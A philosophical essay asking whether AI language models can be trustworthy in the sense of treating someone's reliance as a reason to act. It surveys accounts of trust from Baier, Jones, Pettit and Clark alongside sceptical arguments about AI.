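# Can AI Systems Be Trustworthy in the Sense of Responding to Being Relied Upon?

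## Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers of trust usually distinguish trustworthiness from mere reliability. A reliable agent is likely to do what others expect, whatever the cause, but on most accounts trustworthiness also depends on the cause. Several philosophers hold that a trustworthy agent must recognize that someone is relying on it and treat that as a reason to do what the person is relying on it to do. People now ask AI systems for medical and legal advice and give them long tasks. Whether these systems could be trustworthy in this sense, or at most reliable, is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one.

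Suppose a neighbour walks past your door each day at five to noon, and you have fallen into the habit of leaving for work when you see them. One day the neighbour stays in bed and you are late. You may be annoyed, but you have no complaint against them, since they never agreed to keep time for you and may not know you were relying on them. If they had promised to knock at five to noon and didn't, you would be just as late, but you would have a complaint. C. Thi Nguyen uses a very similar pair of cases in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* to introduce the distinction between reliance and trust. The neighbour who doesn't walk past can only disappoint you, while the one who promised to knock can betray you, or at least let you down.

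The distinction between reliance and trust goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which shaped most later work. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, Baier observes, his neighbours might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, explains that to trust Kant to take his daily walk, the neighbours would have had to think he took it at least partly because they depended on it, and nobody thought that.

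Reliance is acting on the assumption that a person or thing will behave in a certain way, so that you are worse off if it does not. You may expect a stranger across the road to turn left without relying on it, because nothing you are doing depends on it. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, an undated draft paper, says that an expectation becomes reliance when it is part of your plans and their success depends on it. Reliance does not require certainty. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* endorses, someone who relies on an event only has to plan around the supposition that it will happen, and may still doubt that it will. People can rely on anything, including a chair, the weather, an alarm clock or a person's vanity.

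Trust is narrower than reliance. It is an attitude one party takes towards another, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the other party, and either can occur without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the case of Zholia Alemi, whom a court found guilty of fraud after more than 20 years practising as a psychiatrist with no medical qualification. Alemi's patients very likely trusted someone who was not trustworthy. Prejudice produces the opposite error when listeners withhold trust from an honest speaker because of the speaker's race or gender.

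We usually trust someone to do particular things. You may trust a doctor with a prescription but not with your car. When you trust the doctor with a prescription, you depend on both their competence and their willingness, and philosophers disagree about the willingness. Most agree with Katherine Hawley that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", but they disagree about what that factor is.

### Goodwill or probability

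Baier argues that trust, unlike mere reliance, depends on another person's goodwill. In Baier's example, someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. You may have nowhere else to buy food, so you go on relying on the shop although you no longer trust the people who pass through it. You rely on their fear of the new security guards and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, which is a good reason to keep poisoners out. You may also trust the shopkeeper to want the customers to come to no harm. Only this last case involves depending on someone's attitude towards you, and it is the only one in which it makes sense to feel betrayed if you are wrong. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill.

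Baier did not think that goodwill was enough to make someone trustworthy. A trustworthy person must also understand where the job ends. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because they think it would look better may be full of goodwill, but has still acted in an untrustworthy way. The parents gave the babysitter some discretion over how to look after the child, but not over how to decorate the house.

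Later philosophers raised several objections to Baier's appeal to goodwill. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor because of the doctor's professionalism, without thinking about goodwill, and people trust strangers for directions in much the same way. Holton noted that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Trust can also be unwelcome. When somebody relies on you more than you would like, you object to their counting on you rather than to their good opinion of your goodwill. This last case seems the most instructive, because it shifts attention from how the trusted person feels about the other in general to how that person responds to being relied upon. These cases do little to undermine the broader idea that motive matters, but they suggest that the motive Baier identified is one of several that could make trust appropriate.

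A simpler view leaves out motives. Diego Gambetta (1988), in *Can we trust trust*, held that to call someone trustworthy is to say that the probability of their doing something beneficial to us, or at least not harmful, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) quote this definition in full in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, but reject it. Philosophers call positions like Gambetta's risk-assessment views. If the neighbour who walks past and the neighbour who promised to knock both turn up on 98 days out of 100, they are equally trustworthy on this view, because the promise matters only to the extent that it changes the probability.

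The thin view is attractive because an observer can estimate the probability from a track record, and because it applies to a machine as easily as to a person. For many decisions, the odds are also all that anyone needs. But if trust is only a subjective probability, the word adds nothing to "risk" and economists might as well drop it. The economist Oliver Williamson was happy to accept this conclusion. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that it would follow, and take it as a reason to reconsider the definition. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is going home with a young man from school. The father asks his son, who knows the young man, about the man's character and upbringing, not about the probability of an assault. They argue that an estimate of risk comes from beliefs about what the other person is able and willing to do. Those beliefs also guide precautions in a way that a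 probability alone cannot. If two helpers fail equally often, one through clumsiness and the other through indifference, the first needs practice and the second needs watching.

A defender of the thin view can accept all this and reply that the father wants to know about character because it is evidence of conduct, so he is still asking about the odds. Answering this defence requires a case in which the odds stay the same but the judgement of trustworthiness changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers one against Russell Hardin, who held that trustworthy people look after your interests because they have their own interest in maintaining the relationship. In the example, an employer treats the women on his staff well for years because he wants to keep them near as objects of sexual daydreams. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he treated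 them well. Some of their unease might be worry that the good treatment would end when the daydreams did, but it is hard to believe that a guarantee of continued good treatment would remove all of it. Karen Jones, whose own account centres on the response to being counted on, objects more generally that risk-assessment views leave no distinction between trust and reliance.

Nguyen instead disputes the traditional assumption that only agents can be trusted. When climbers say they trust a rope, they mean that they rely on it and have stopped asking whether it will hold. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it in this sense. Nguyen calls this kind of trust an unquestioning attitude and argues that people can feel something close to betrayal when a rope or their memory fails, because they had made it part of their own functioning. He presents it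 as a second form of trust, alongside trust between agents, and does not claim that a rope deserves moral blame. Many people surely take this attitude towards software already, but this does not show whether the software has any disposition to respond to them.

*From Trust to Trustworthiness* adds that an account of trust needs a matching account of trustworthiness, which is a useful rule for keeping these positions apart. If trust is only a confident forecast, a trustworthy party is one that fulfils it. If trustworthiness requires a certain kind of motive, a person who merely forecasts good results has recognised only reliability. Much confusion about AI comes from combining one account's idea of trust with the other's idea of trustworthiness.

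### The policy use of "trustworthy AI"

In policy and engineering, "trustworthy AI" usually refers to a list of desirable properties, such as safety, accuracy, robustness against errors and attacks, privacy, fairness and transparency. Engineers can work on each of these properties, and regulators can ask for evidence of each. The European Commission published general principles for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and a large technical literature has developed around them.

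These lists concern a different question from the one philosophers ask about the neighbour. A lift can be safe, accurate and robust, and its maker can be open about how it works, without the lift responding to anyone's dependence on it. Durán and Pozzi divide the subject along this line. Under reliance, they place the dispute over what entitles people to believe an AI system's outputs. Some writers want the system's inner workings laid open, while others accept that these will stay obscure and look for indirect signs of reliability, such as technical robustness. Under the extra factor, they place questions about responsibility, commitment and goodwill, including whether anyone can expect an AI to have their interests "at heart". They note that demanding an apology from a car seems out of place, and some philosophers conclude that AI is the wrong sort of thing to trust.

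The two questions are related because competence is part of trustworthiness on nearly every account. A system that somehow responded to a patient's reliance on it but got the dose wrong would be no use to the patient. But a system could satisfy every item on a policy list and still leave open the philosophers' question of whether it can respond to being relied upon.

### Language models and how researchers test them

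The AI systems at issue here are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers first train to continue text. A program gives the network passages from a very large body of writing and has it predict the next word or fragment of a word. After each prediction, the program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. To write a reply, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

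At this stage a model will continue any kind of text, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, known as post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a growing focus of efforts to improve AI. In one common method, people compare replies and mark the better one. Developers build a second model that predicts these judgements, then adjust the language model to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely. Another method uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. Both methods reward the output. A careful answer earns the same reward whether the model produced it because a user was depending on it or because raters tend to like answers that sound careful, so the reward alone does not show which disposition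 the training produced.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The model writes an instruction, for example to search the web or run a program. Software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model writes its next instruction. The model can respond to a particular person's reliance only if that reliance shows up in this text. A user might write that they will give their child whatever dose the model names, or an agent's instructions might include a note that a colleague will build on its results in the morning. Without any such sign, the model is like the neighbour who does not know that someone is using them as a clock.

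Researchers use behavioural evaluations to test how a model acts in set situations, without looking inside it. They write the situations, run the model on each one, often many times, and score the results by a fixed rule, which a person, a simple program or another model may apply. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of runs in which an agent did what it had said it would do. Researchers can also compare two versions of a situation that differ in one detail, for instance with and without the sentence about the child's dose. On Gambetta's view, a rate from sufficiently realistic situations is nearly all one could want to know about trustworthiness, since it estimates the probability in his definition. On Baier's view, the rate does not establish the motive, and comparing two versions narrows the possible motives only as far as the changed detail allows.

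## What it means to respond to being relied upon

Karen Jones gave the best-known account of responding to being relied upon in a 2012 article called *Trustworthiness*, of which *From Trust to Trustworthiness* is a draft. Her definition relates a person who might do the relying (A), a person they might rely on (B), and a domain, or area of life, in which the two deal with each other (D). B is trustworthy for A in D if B is competent in D and would take the fact that A was counting on B there as "a compelling reason for acting as counted on". Alfano and Huijts start from this published wording in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*. The draft has only "a compelling reason for action", which is too loose because a swindler also treats the fact that you are counting on them as a reason for action, in their case for taking your money.

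Most other accounts also include the competence clause. The definition specifies a domain because people are trustworthy in some matters and not in others. The word "would" makes trustworthiness a disposition, so B can be trustworthy even if A never relies on B.

### Counting on someone, and taking that as a reason

Jones calls reliance "counting on." Usually A creates the dependency by making a plan that requires B to act in a certain way. Sometimes A has no choice, as when a patient seriously doubts the only doctor within reach.

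Jones argues that we need a separate concept of trustworthiness because people can respond to dependency in a way that most things cannot. A river cannot respond to the plans of a town downstream, so the town can only build embankments. Dogs can anticipate what other dogs will do and adjust to it. People can also take into account that someone else's plan rests on an assumption about what they will do, which requires some grasp of what others believe and expect. But they can understand this without using it for the other person's benefit. Share traders guess what other traders will do, knowing that the others are guessing too, but nobody expects a trader to hold on to falling shares because someone else needs the price to stay up. Trust involves A counting on B to respond to the fact that A is counting on B.

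To take something as a reason, in Jones's sense, is to give it a justifying role in deciding what to do. It may weigh for or against an action, or change the weight of another consideration. Saying that B takes A's reliance as a reason is a claim about B's psychology. Jones's account is neutral on whether "A is counting on me" really is a good reason, though Jones thinks it sometimes is, depending on who is counting on whom for what. B doesn't have to think those exact words. B may think "I can't let them down", or may act from habit and reflect only when some temptation threatens to disrupt it. So A's reliance can play a part without B consciously thinking about A, and a fluent statement about A's needs is not proof that it did.

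"Compelling" falls between "relevant" and "decisive". A compelling reason can be outweighed, but not easily. A babysitter who leaves because a better party has come up has not treated the parents' reliance as compelling, but one who leaves the child with a neighbour to drive an injured person to hospital may well have. In Jones's version, trustworthy people either do what they were relied on to do or have an explanation that excuses them. There is no exact threshold, and people will disagree about particular excuses. Jones accepts this as a fact about how we assess each other, which seems right, although it makes trustworthiness harder to score from a record of conduct.

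Jones uses this account to argue against the thin view, on which being trustworthy is only being likely enough to do the useful thing. On that view any motive will do, including fear, habit, vanity and love. According to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a category this broad explains only that its members are likely to do the useful thing, which is already part of the definition. It also gives no guidance on how to make people more trustworthy, since what makes a frightened person more reliable has little in common with what makes a friend more reliable. The thin view also leaves out A, because it describes only a relation between B and an action.

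"Explains nothing" is perhaps too strong, since a bus company that knows a driver turns up on 98 days out of 100 can plan its timetable. But the company cannot tell from that figure what will happen when the driver's supervisor retires or the depot stops checking the log. To predict that, it needs to know why the driver turns up, so this part of Jones's argument holds even for a reader who cares only about prediction.

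### The fear test

Suppose B is afraid of A. B will carefully track what A expects, perhaps more carefully than a friend would, and will try hard to do it. Jones denies that B is treating A's reliance as a reason. B is tracking the prospect of punishment, and attends to A's expectations only because they signal it. Now imagine that on one occasion B knows there is no prospect of punishment, though B is still afraid of A in general and A is still counting on B. If B then makes no effort to do what A expects, A's reliance was not what moved B before.

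Jones distinguishes a reason from the background that makes someone responsive to it. A compassionate person would not have helped without compassion, but their reason for helping is that someone needs help. Friendship, conscientiousness and professional pride can likewise make a person responsive to the thought that someone is counting on them. This answers the objection that friendship would fail the same test. A friend might stop coming through if the friendship ended, but A's reliance could still be the friend's reason rather than a marker for something else. The test therefore has to leave the background in place and remove only the payoff on this occasion. A person who acts only from fear has no further use for your expectations once they are certain of escaping punishment this time, while a friend who is certain you will never find out still has you to think of. Jones also mentions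 a mixed case, in which the child of a stern but revered father may be responding both to the threat of punishment and to being counted on.

Jones uses the same argument against Russell Hardin's view, which has had more influence in political science than in philosophy. Hardin holds that trustworthy people look after your interests in order to keep their relationship with you going. In his terms, when B is trustworthy towards A, B's interests "encapsulate" some of A's. This requires more than interests that happen to coincide, because B has to pay attention to what A expects. The view also explains much everyday behaviour, such as why a garage that depends on repeat customers tends to mend their cars properly.

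Hardin's own example comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer and a merchant named Trifonov use army funds for private profit, and the arrangement works well for both while it lasts. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies the arrangement ever existed. Jones concludes that the officer's expectations had only ever been a marker for Trifonov's profit.

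The conclusion is probably right, but the example is not a clean version of the fear test, because Trifonov's interest in the relationship ends with the posting, and Hardin puts that interest in the background. Hardin could say that Trifonov only shows what happens when the background is gone, just as a friend might stop being reliable after the friendship ended. A fairer test would keep the posting and the profits going and give Trifonov one chance to pocket a payment and blame the courier. This version does count against Hardin, because nothing in the encapsulated-interest account gives Trifonov a reason to refuse.

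People's judgements about such cases vary more than the literature suggests. Clark (2024), in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, describes a buyer who pays a cheap supplier generously to keep the relationship going, then drops the supplier when a cheaper one enters the market. Clark thinks this is untrustworthy, but reports that a significant number of people at talks and conferences disagreed. Clark suggests that in a competitive market everyone may have been led to understand that buyers stay loyal only while the price is competitive. If so, the buyer did not fail to respond to the supplier's reliance, because the supplier was not entitled to rely on more than the current order.

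### Noticing what people rely on you for

To respond to reliance, B has to notice it. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* describes two ways this can go wrong. Some people are too ready to think that others are counting on them, and become meddlesome. Others routinely let people down because they don't realize that anyone is counting on them. Either fault can make a well-meaning person untrustworthy.

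Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time. Jones thinks Kant was probably trustworthy as a clock, because he was an obliging person who would have taken their reliance seriously if he had known about it. But his walks were not evidence of this while he did not know. If he had found out and kept walking at the same hour partly because they relied on him, his walks would have begun to express his trustworthiness, even though an observer timing them would have recorded no change.

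B must also have a fair idea of what A is relying on B to do, which is seldom a single specific act. Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, argues that nobody can fully specify a task in advance. If Limor asks Deedee to deliver a parcel to the Clarkes, Deedee may find that they have moved, either a few doors away or to another country. A trembling child may answer the door and say that the parents should have been back last night. Limor might try to cover everything with a rule such as "if you can't deliver it, bring it back", but Limor would not want Deedee to follow that rule in one of Shemmer's cases, where someone has attached a time bomb to the parcel and there is just enough time left to return it to Limor.

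Shemmer considers five standards for what a trustworthy person does when the instructions don't cover a situation: do anything at all, complete the task as well as possible, do what morality requires, do what is best for the person who gave the task, or do what that person would have wanted, given their aim, had they foreseen the situation. Shemmer defends a version of the last. This fits Jones's account, in which one person often relies on another to advance a vaguely described project. It also explains why responding to reliance takes more than obedience. Someone who follows an instruction to the letter but produces a result the other person plainly would not have wanted has not responded to that person's reliance. Jones adds that it can be hard to be trustworthy toward someone from a very different culture, because you may be willing to respond but not know when or how.

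So far this describes what Jones calls basic trustworthiness, but Jones thinks we usually want more from people, because trustworthiness that nobody can detect is of little use to those looking for someone to rely on. A person is *richly* trustworthy for you if you can also count on them in at least some areas and they are willing and able to signal reliably which areas those are. This takes self-knowledge, since people who overrate or underrate their competence cannot signal it accurately. It also takes some sense of what the other person will read as a signal. Whether we like it or not, people already infer from our jobs, manners and past conduct what they can count on us for, and a richly trustworthy person corrects them when they are wrong. If someone relies on them for something they don't intend to do, they say so and invite that person to stop relying on them for it.

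Alfano and Huijts suggest two ways to send such signals. People can explain how they reached a decision as well as what they decided, so that others can see which considerations influence them. They can also get someone whom others already trust to vouch for them. A skilled deceiver could use either method to seem trustworthy, and the first depends on people showing the reasoning they actually used.

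Alfano and Huijts also list a concern for reputation among the motives that can make people responsive to dependency. This is hard to reconcile with the fear test. In a village where news travels fast, a concern for reputation will often make people act dependably, but if B cares only about what the neighbours will say, A's reliance matters to B only as a sign that letting A down would cause gossip.

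### Good opinion as a motive

Philip Pettit's *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) centres on a motive close to reputation. Most people want others to think well of them. When you visibly rely on someone, you show that you think well of them, or are at least prepared to. If they let you down, they lose your good opinion and perhaps that of anyone watching, so your reliance gives them a new motive to come through. The "cunning" lies in getting decent conduct out of a motive that is not especially noble. This also means that you can sometimes sensibly rely on a person whose loyalty or virtue you know very little about.

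Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, distinguishes two grounds for expecting someone to respond to your reliance. You may believe that they are trustworthy, or that they want esteem and will respond to the good opinion that an act of trust communicates or promises. You may also believe both.

The mechanism is surely real, but Jones denies that the desire for esteem is a direct response to being counted on. In a note to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones remarks that the love of esteem ties people only loosely to what others are counting on them to do, because the two can easily diverge. Suppose you are counting on a colleague to check some figures overnight. If the colleague wants only your good opinion, convincing you that the figures had been checked would work just as well as checking them. Dropping the figures to work on a talk that will impress the whole office might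 work even better. Your reliance is a marker for your approval here, as it was a marker for punishment in the case of fear. Jones also cites Victoria McGeer's argument that seeking esteem is a manipulative and unstable foundation for responding to trust.

Jones does allow esteem an indirect role. We tend to like people who seem to like us, and liking someone can make us responsive to the fact that they are counting on us. The effect soon fades if we come to think they are exploiting our good nature. Wanting to be admired also differs from wanting to deserve admiration. A person who wants to deserve your good opinion has a reason to check the figures properly even if you will never know, so this desire can pass the test that the desire to be admired fails.

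### Responsiveness as a capacity

In *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017), McGeer and Pettit move the emphasis from a particular motive to a capacity. On their account, you trust someone when you rely on them to do something, make that reliance manifest to them, and expect that seeing it will give them a reason to do it. Pettit had already described the last condition in much the same way, as an expectation that manifesting reliance will increase the other person's "reason and motive to prove reliable". Jones's conditions are slightly weaker, since B can show trustworthiness towards someone who doesn't expect their reliance to give B a reason, provided that B can tell they are counting on B.

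McGeer and Pettit think the expectation is reasonable because the other person has a capacity to respond to manifest reliance. Responding once is not enough to show this capacity. If you catch one ball with your eyes shut, you were lucky. People will say that you can catch only if you would also have caught the ball had it come a little higher or faster. Similarly, someone who comes through today may have done so because it was convenient. Crediting them with the capacity means saying that they would also have come through in a range of other circumstances, such as if they had been tired or the favour had been duller.

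A trustworthy person need not usually be motivated by the fact that someone is relying on them. Suppose you look after a friend's dog every August because you love the dog. If anyone asked why you did it, you would talk about the dog, not your friend's reliance on you. One August the dog is old and bad-tempered and you would rather go away, but you stay because your friend is counting on you. Their reliance was a back-up motive all along, one that would move you if your affection for the dog wasn't enough. Allowing for back-up motives is a sensible amendment to the view that trustworthy people are always thinking about their duties. But it also means that in the earlier years you would have behaved exactly like someone who only loved the dog.

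McGeer and Pettit distinguish two ways such a disposition can be strong. Its dependability is how wide a range of suitable occasions trigger it, and its durability is how well it withstands disturbances. A thermostat is dependable if it turns on the heating whenever the room falls below the chosen temperature, not only in a hard frost, and durable if it keeps doing so after being knocked or when the mains supply is unsteady. A thermostat or a person can have either strength without the other. Someone may respond to every kind of reliance, from a dying relative's to that of a stranger asking for directions, but fail to do so whenever there is money to be made. Another person may respond only to family, but do so whatever the temptation.

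Plato's story of the ring of Gyges describes an extreme disturbance, in which a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Responsiveness that disappears when no one can see the person is not durable. The ring removes both punishment and admiration, so it tests for fear and the love of esteem together. It goes further than Jones's test in one respect, but a failure under the ring shows only that the disposition gave way, not why. The wearer may never have cared about anyone's reliance, or may have cared a little and found a kingdom too tempting. Telling these apart would require letting the wearer act unseen without also offering a kingdom.

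The "empowering" in the title refers to the claim that being trusted can strengthen the capacity to respond to being relied upon. When someone shows that they consider you reliable, they make the reason to come through vivid at a moment when you might have overlooked it. With enough repetition, you may get better at seeing such reasons unprompted. Jones argues similarly, drawing on McGeer's earlier work. Parents tell a child that others are counting on them before the child reliably cares, partly to make the child care. Adults also respond to hopeful trust, in which someone treats them as more capable and responsive than they have so far shown themselves to be.

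Even if other people's trust supports a person's capacity to respond to being relied upon, that capacity need not be a response to their attention. Children learn arithmetic by pleasing teachers, and most of them still get the right answer when no teacher is present. Similarly, how a person became responsive to being relied upon does not settle whether they would remain so without others' attention.

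### Offering one's reliability

None of this explains why another person's reliance should give them a claim on you. People can come to depend on you without your consent and in odd ways. Clark objects that if trustworthy people had to respond to everyone who counted on them, they would have no time for their own lives and might face contradictory demands. Suppose you bet that your friend will be late for dinner. You are now counting on your friend to be late, and your friend is able to be late, but it would be strange to say that a trustworthy friend would turn up late. Clark thinks McGeer and Pettit's account has the same problem, because reliance can be manifest and still be odd.

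Jones can partly answer this. Since trustworthiness is relative to a person and a domain, a friend who ignores your bet has shown only that they are not trustworthy for you regarding your bets, which may not be a fault. Jones explicitly denies that trustworthiness is a virtue, partly because its demands can fundamentally conflict. For example, one side may count on a spy in an enemy's headquarters to advance its cause, while the other counts on the same spy to wreck that cause. But Jones does not offer a principle for telling which reliance deserves a response.

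Clark proposes that the obligation comes from offering your reliability to another person as a reason for them to act. In Clark's main example, Arturo complains about his journey to work, and Bella says that she drives past his office every day and could give him a lift. Bella has given Arturo a reason to change his plans, much as she would have by telling him about a direct train. Two norms apply whenever people offer each other reasons like this. The first, which Clark calls endorsement, is that you should think the reason is a good one for the other person. The second, ownership, is that you accept responsibility for what the reason contributes to their decision. As evidence for these norms, Clark points out that people have to take trouble to cancel them, with phrases such as "don't come running to me when...".

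For most reasons, the two norms demand little. If the train Bella recommended turns out to be cancelled every other morning, she owes Arturo some acknowledgement that she suggested it, but she could not have made it run. The lift is different because the reason she offered was her own reliability, which she has the power to maintain. Having endorsed it as a good reason and accepted responsibility for it, she is obliged to turn up. If she is running late one morning, she should not weigh her own punctuality against Arturo's wait, because the obligation excludes considerations of that kind. She may, however, stop to help if she witnesses a car crash.

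The obligation extends only as far as the offer, which depends on what others can reasonably take you to have offered. If the *Financial Times* crossword has regularly contained a certain word at the start of the month, and I decide to propose to my partner only if it appears on 2 January, the setter owes me nothing. Nor do you owe your neighbours anything if they have learned to copy which bin you put out, since that is your own affair. You can also limit an offer in advance, as another of Clark's drivers does when she says that she will give lifts for a few weeks and is not a taxi service. But an offer binds you even if the other person only half hears it. If you offer two colleagues a lift home from a party and one thinks the other is driving, you should still take both. Clark presents this as an advantage over Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness as keeping one's commitments,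 since we usually think a commitment binds only when the other person has taken it up.

For Clark, being trustworthy on a single occasion does not depend on your motive. A stranger on a station platform who catches your eye and helps with directions is trustworthy for that purpose, even if they smiled only to avoid a less appealing traveller. A robustly trustworthy person must meet three further conditions: they are competent to fulfil the obligations they take on, they are disposed to fulfil them even when they have no other reason to, and they take care not to offer what they can't deliver. The second condition has the same structure as McGeer and Pettit's back-up motive, although Clark reaches it by a different route and appeals to an obligation rather than to the reliance itself.

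Clark's account is the better guide to when someone has a right to complain, but it seems too narrow as an account of responding to reliance. Suppose your neighbour notices that you use their porch light to find your own steps in the dark, and starts leaving it on until you are home. They have offered you nothing, and on Clark's view they would not have wronged you by switching it off. But they are still responding to your reliance in the sense Jones describes.

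### Conditions for any candidate

These accounts differ over what gives reliance its force, but they agree enough about the disposition to yield a set of conditions. A candidate, human or not, would have to meet the following conditions for a given person and area of activity.

- It is competent in that area.
- It can tell when the person is relying on it and roughly what for, including in situations that their instructions did not foresee, and it does not see reliance where there is none.
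- It treats that reliance as a reason to do what the person is relying on it to do, with enough weight that convenience or a modest gain elsewhere does not displace it.
- It would still do so if the prospect of punishment, reward or approval disappeared and the reliance remained.
- It does this across a reasonable range of occasions and under a reasonable amount of temptation.

Rich trustworthiness also requires the candidate to let people know what they can and cannot count on it for. Clark would add that the candidate owes a response only where it has offered its reliability, or where people could reasonably think it has.

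Jones holds that people can be trustworthy without warm feelings, shared values or a continuing relationship. The only goodwill they need is the minimal kind that consists in the response itself. The third condition is the hardest to apply beyond human beings, because Jones explains taking something as a reason by the part it plays in an agent's deliberation. The condition therefore presupposes that the candidate deliberates, or does something close enough to it.

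## Whether an AI system can take someone's reliance as a reason

Several philosophers have concluded that AI systems cannot treat anyone's reliance as a reason, however well they perform. Their arguments differ in detail, but most follow this outline:

1. A trustworthy party takes the fact that someone is relying on it as a reason to do what that person is relying on it to do.
2. Taking a fact as a reason requires some further capacity, such as feeling, moral responsibility or understanding.
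3. AI systems lack that capacity.
4. Therefore AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

Premise 1 comes from Jones's definition. Premise 2 is harder to assess, because different sceptics have different capacities in mind. Some capacities that AI systems plainly lack may not be necessary for responding to reliance.

### Four versions of the argument

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI systems lack the conscious feeling and moral responsibility that trust requires. Ryan disagrees with an expert group set up by the European Commission, which had proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of theory. Rational theories treat trust as a prediction, affective theories say it depends on goodwill, and normative theories say it depends on what the trusted party ought to do. AI systems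 satisfy the rational theories, but Ryan thinks these only describe reliance. AI systems fail the affective theories because they cannot consciously feel satisfaction or suffering, and Ryan doubts that anything can matter to an agent that feels nothing. They fail the normative theories because nobody can sensibly hold them responsible for what they do.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that AI systems have no motivation, and so have neither goodwill towards a patient nor an interest in keeping up a relationship with one. Hatherley adds that if a system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, people will generally blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital rather than the system. For Hatherley, saying that you trust an AI is like saying that you trust the sun to rise. Hatherley worries that if AI systems come to diagnose better than doctors, doctors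 will have a duty to defer to them. Systems that cannot respond to a patient's reliance would then make decisions that used to rest with doctors, who can.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, focuses on sources of information. You would not trust an informant who did not believe what they told you, even if it was true. Pritchard uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a schoolteacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution well because the job requires it. The pupils learn the truth, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out. Pritchard thinks generative AI, which produces text or images, imitates human reasoning without understanding the words it produces. It can therefore neither believe nor disbelieve them, so, like a thermometer, it cannot even be insincere.

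Drawing on Jones and Thomas Simpson, the philosopher Pepijn Al (2023) argues in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* that the function of trust is to make us less vulnerable when we depend on others. Letting a trustworthy friend know that you are counting on them to keep a secret gives them an extra reason to keep it, whereas expecting your car not to break down does nothing to prevent a breakdown. In a summary for general readers, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al adds that trusting YouTube will not make it recommend better videos. This version of the argument rests directly on the claim that AI systems do not respond to being relied upon, so it needs no theory of feeling or blame and is the easiest version to test.

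### Feeling, blame and understanding

Ryan and Hatherley both support the appeal to goodwill by quoting a 1996 article in which Jones made optimism about the other person's goodwill part of trust. By 2012, however, Jones held that the only goodwill a trustworthy person needs is responsiveness to being relied upon. On this later account, a nurse who feels nothing for a patient is trustworthy if the nurse checks the drip again because the patient depends on it.

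Ryan could reply that the nurse is still a person to whom things matter, even on a night when they feel numb. This is a better argument, but "matter" has two senses. Something can matter to you because it makes you better or worse off, or because it carries weight in what you do. Satisfaction and suffering involve the first sense, while Jones's definition uses the second. To connect them, Ryan would need to show that only something with feelings can give weight to a consideration. A chess program that gives up a pawn to protect its king seems to be a small counterexample.

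Ryan also describes an AI system's emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed. That fits software whose rules are written by programmers, but nobody writes out the rules by which a language model answers a frightened parent. Training does shape the model from outside, but upbringing also shapes whether children come to care about being relied upon.

Hatherley quotes a harder case from Russell Hardin, who would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to find out what his interests were and try to serve them. On Hardin's encapsulated-interest view, the automaton is not trustworthy because it has no interest of its own in the relationship. Someone who rejects that view could still exclude the automaton on Jones's account, because a machine that serves your interests whether or not you are counting on it is not responding to your reliance. But this reason would not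 exclude a machine that did respond to it.

The appeal to blame has different problems. In an example Ryan discusses, Herman Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down, but thinks it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that only full moral agents can betray anyone. Even if that is right, it does not show that only full moral agents can respond to reliance. A seven-year-old who goes out in the rain to feed the neighbours' cat, because the neighbours are counting on it, is responding to their reliance. Yet if the cat went hungry, the neighbours would mostly blame the parents, who agreed to the arrangement.

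The sceptics disagree about whether dogs can be trustworthy. Ryan thinks a dog that tears up the couch can disappoint people but not betray them, just like a lift that is out of order. Pepijn Al thinks a dog can be trustworthy if it responds to its owner's trust, unlike a parrot that merely talks on command. If Al is right, trustworthiness does not require moral responsibility, since few people think dogs are morally responsible. Obligations may not be limited to moral agents either. Kelp and Simion (2025) argue that anything with a function should perform it, as a heart should pump blood.

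The psychologist Bertram Malle reports in *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?* that 70% of people consider robots and AI possible targets of blame. About 20% decline to judge whether a robot is morally trustworthy, and people decline more often when the robot looks simple. These reactions count against the claim that blaming an AI strikes everyone as absurd, but they do not show that blame is ever appropriate.

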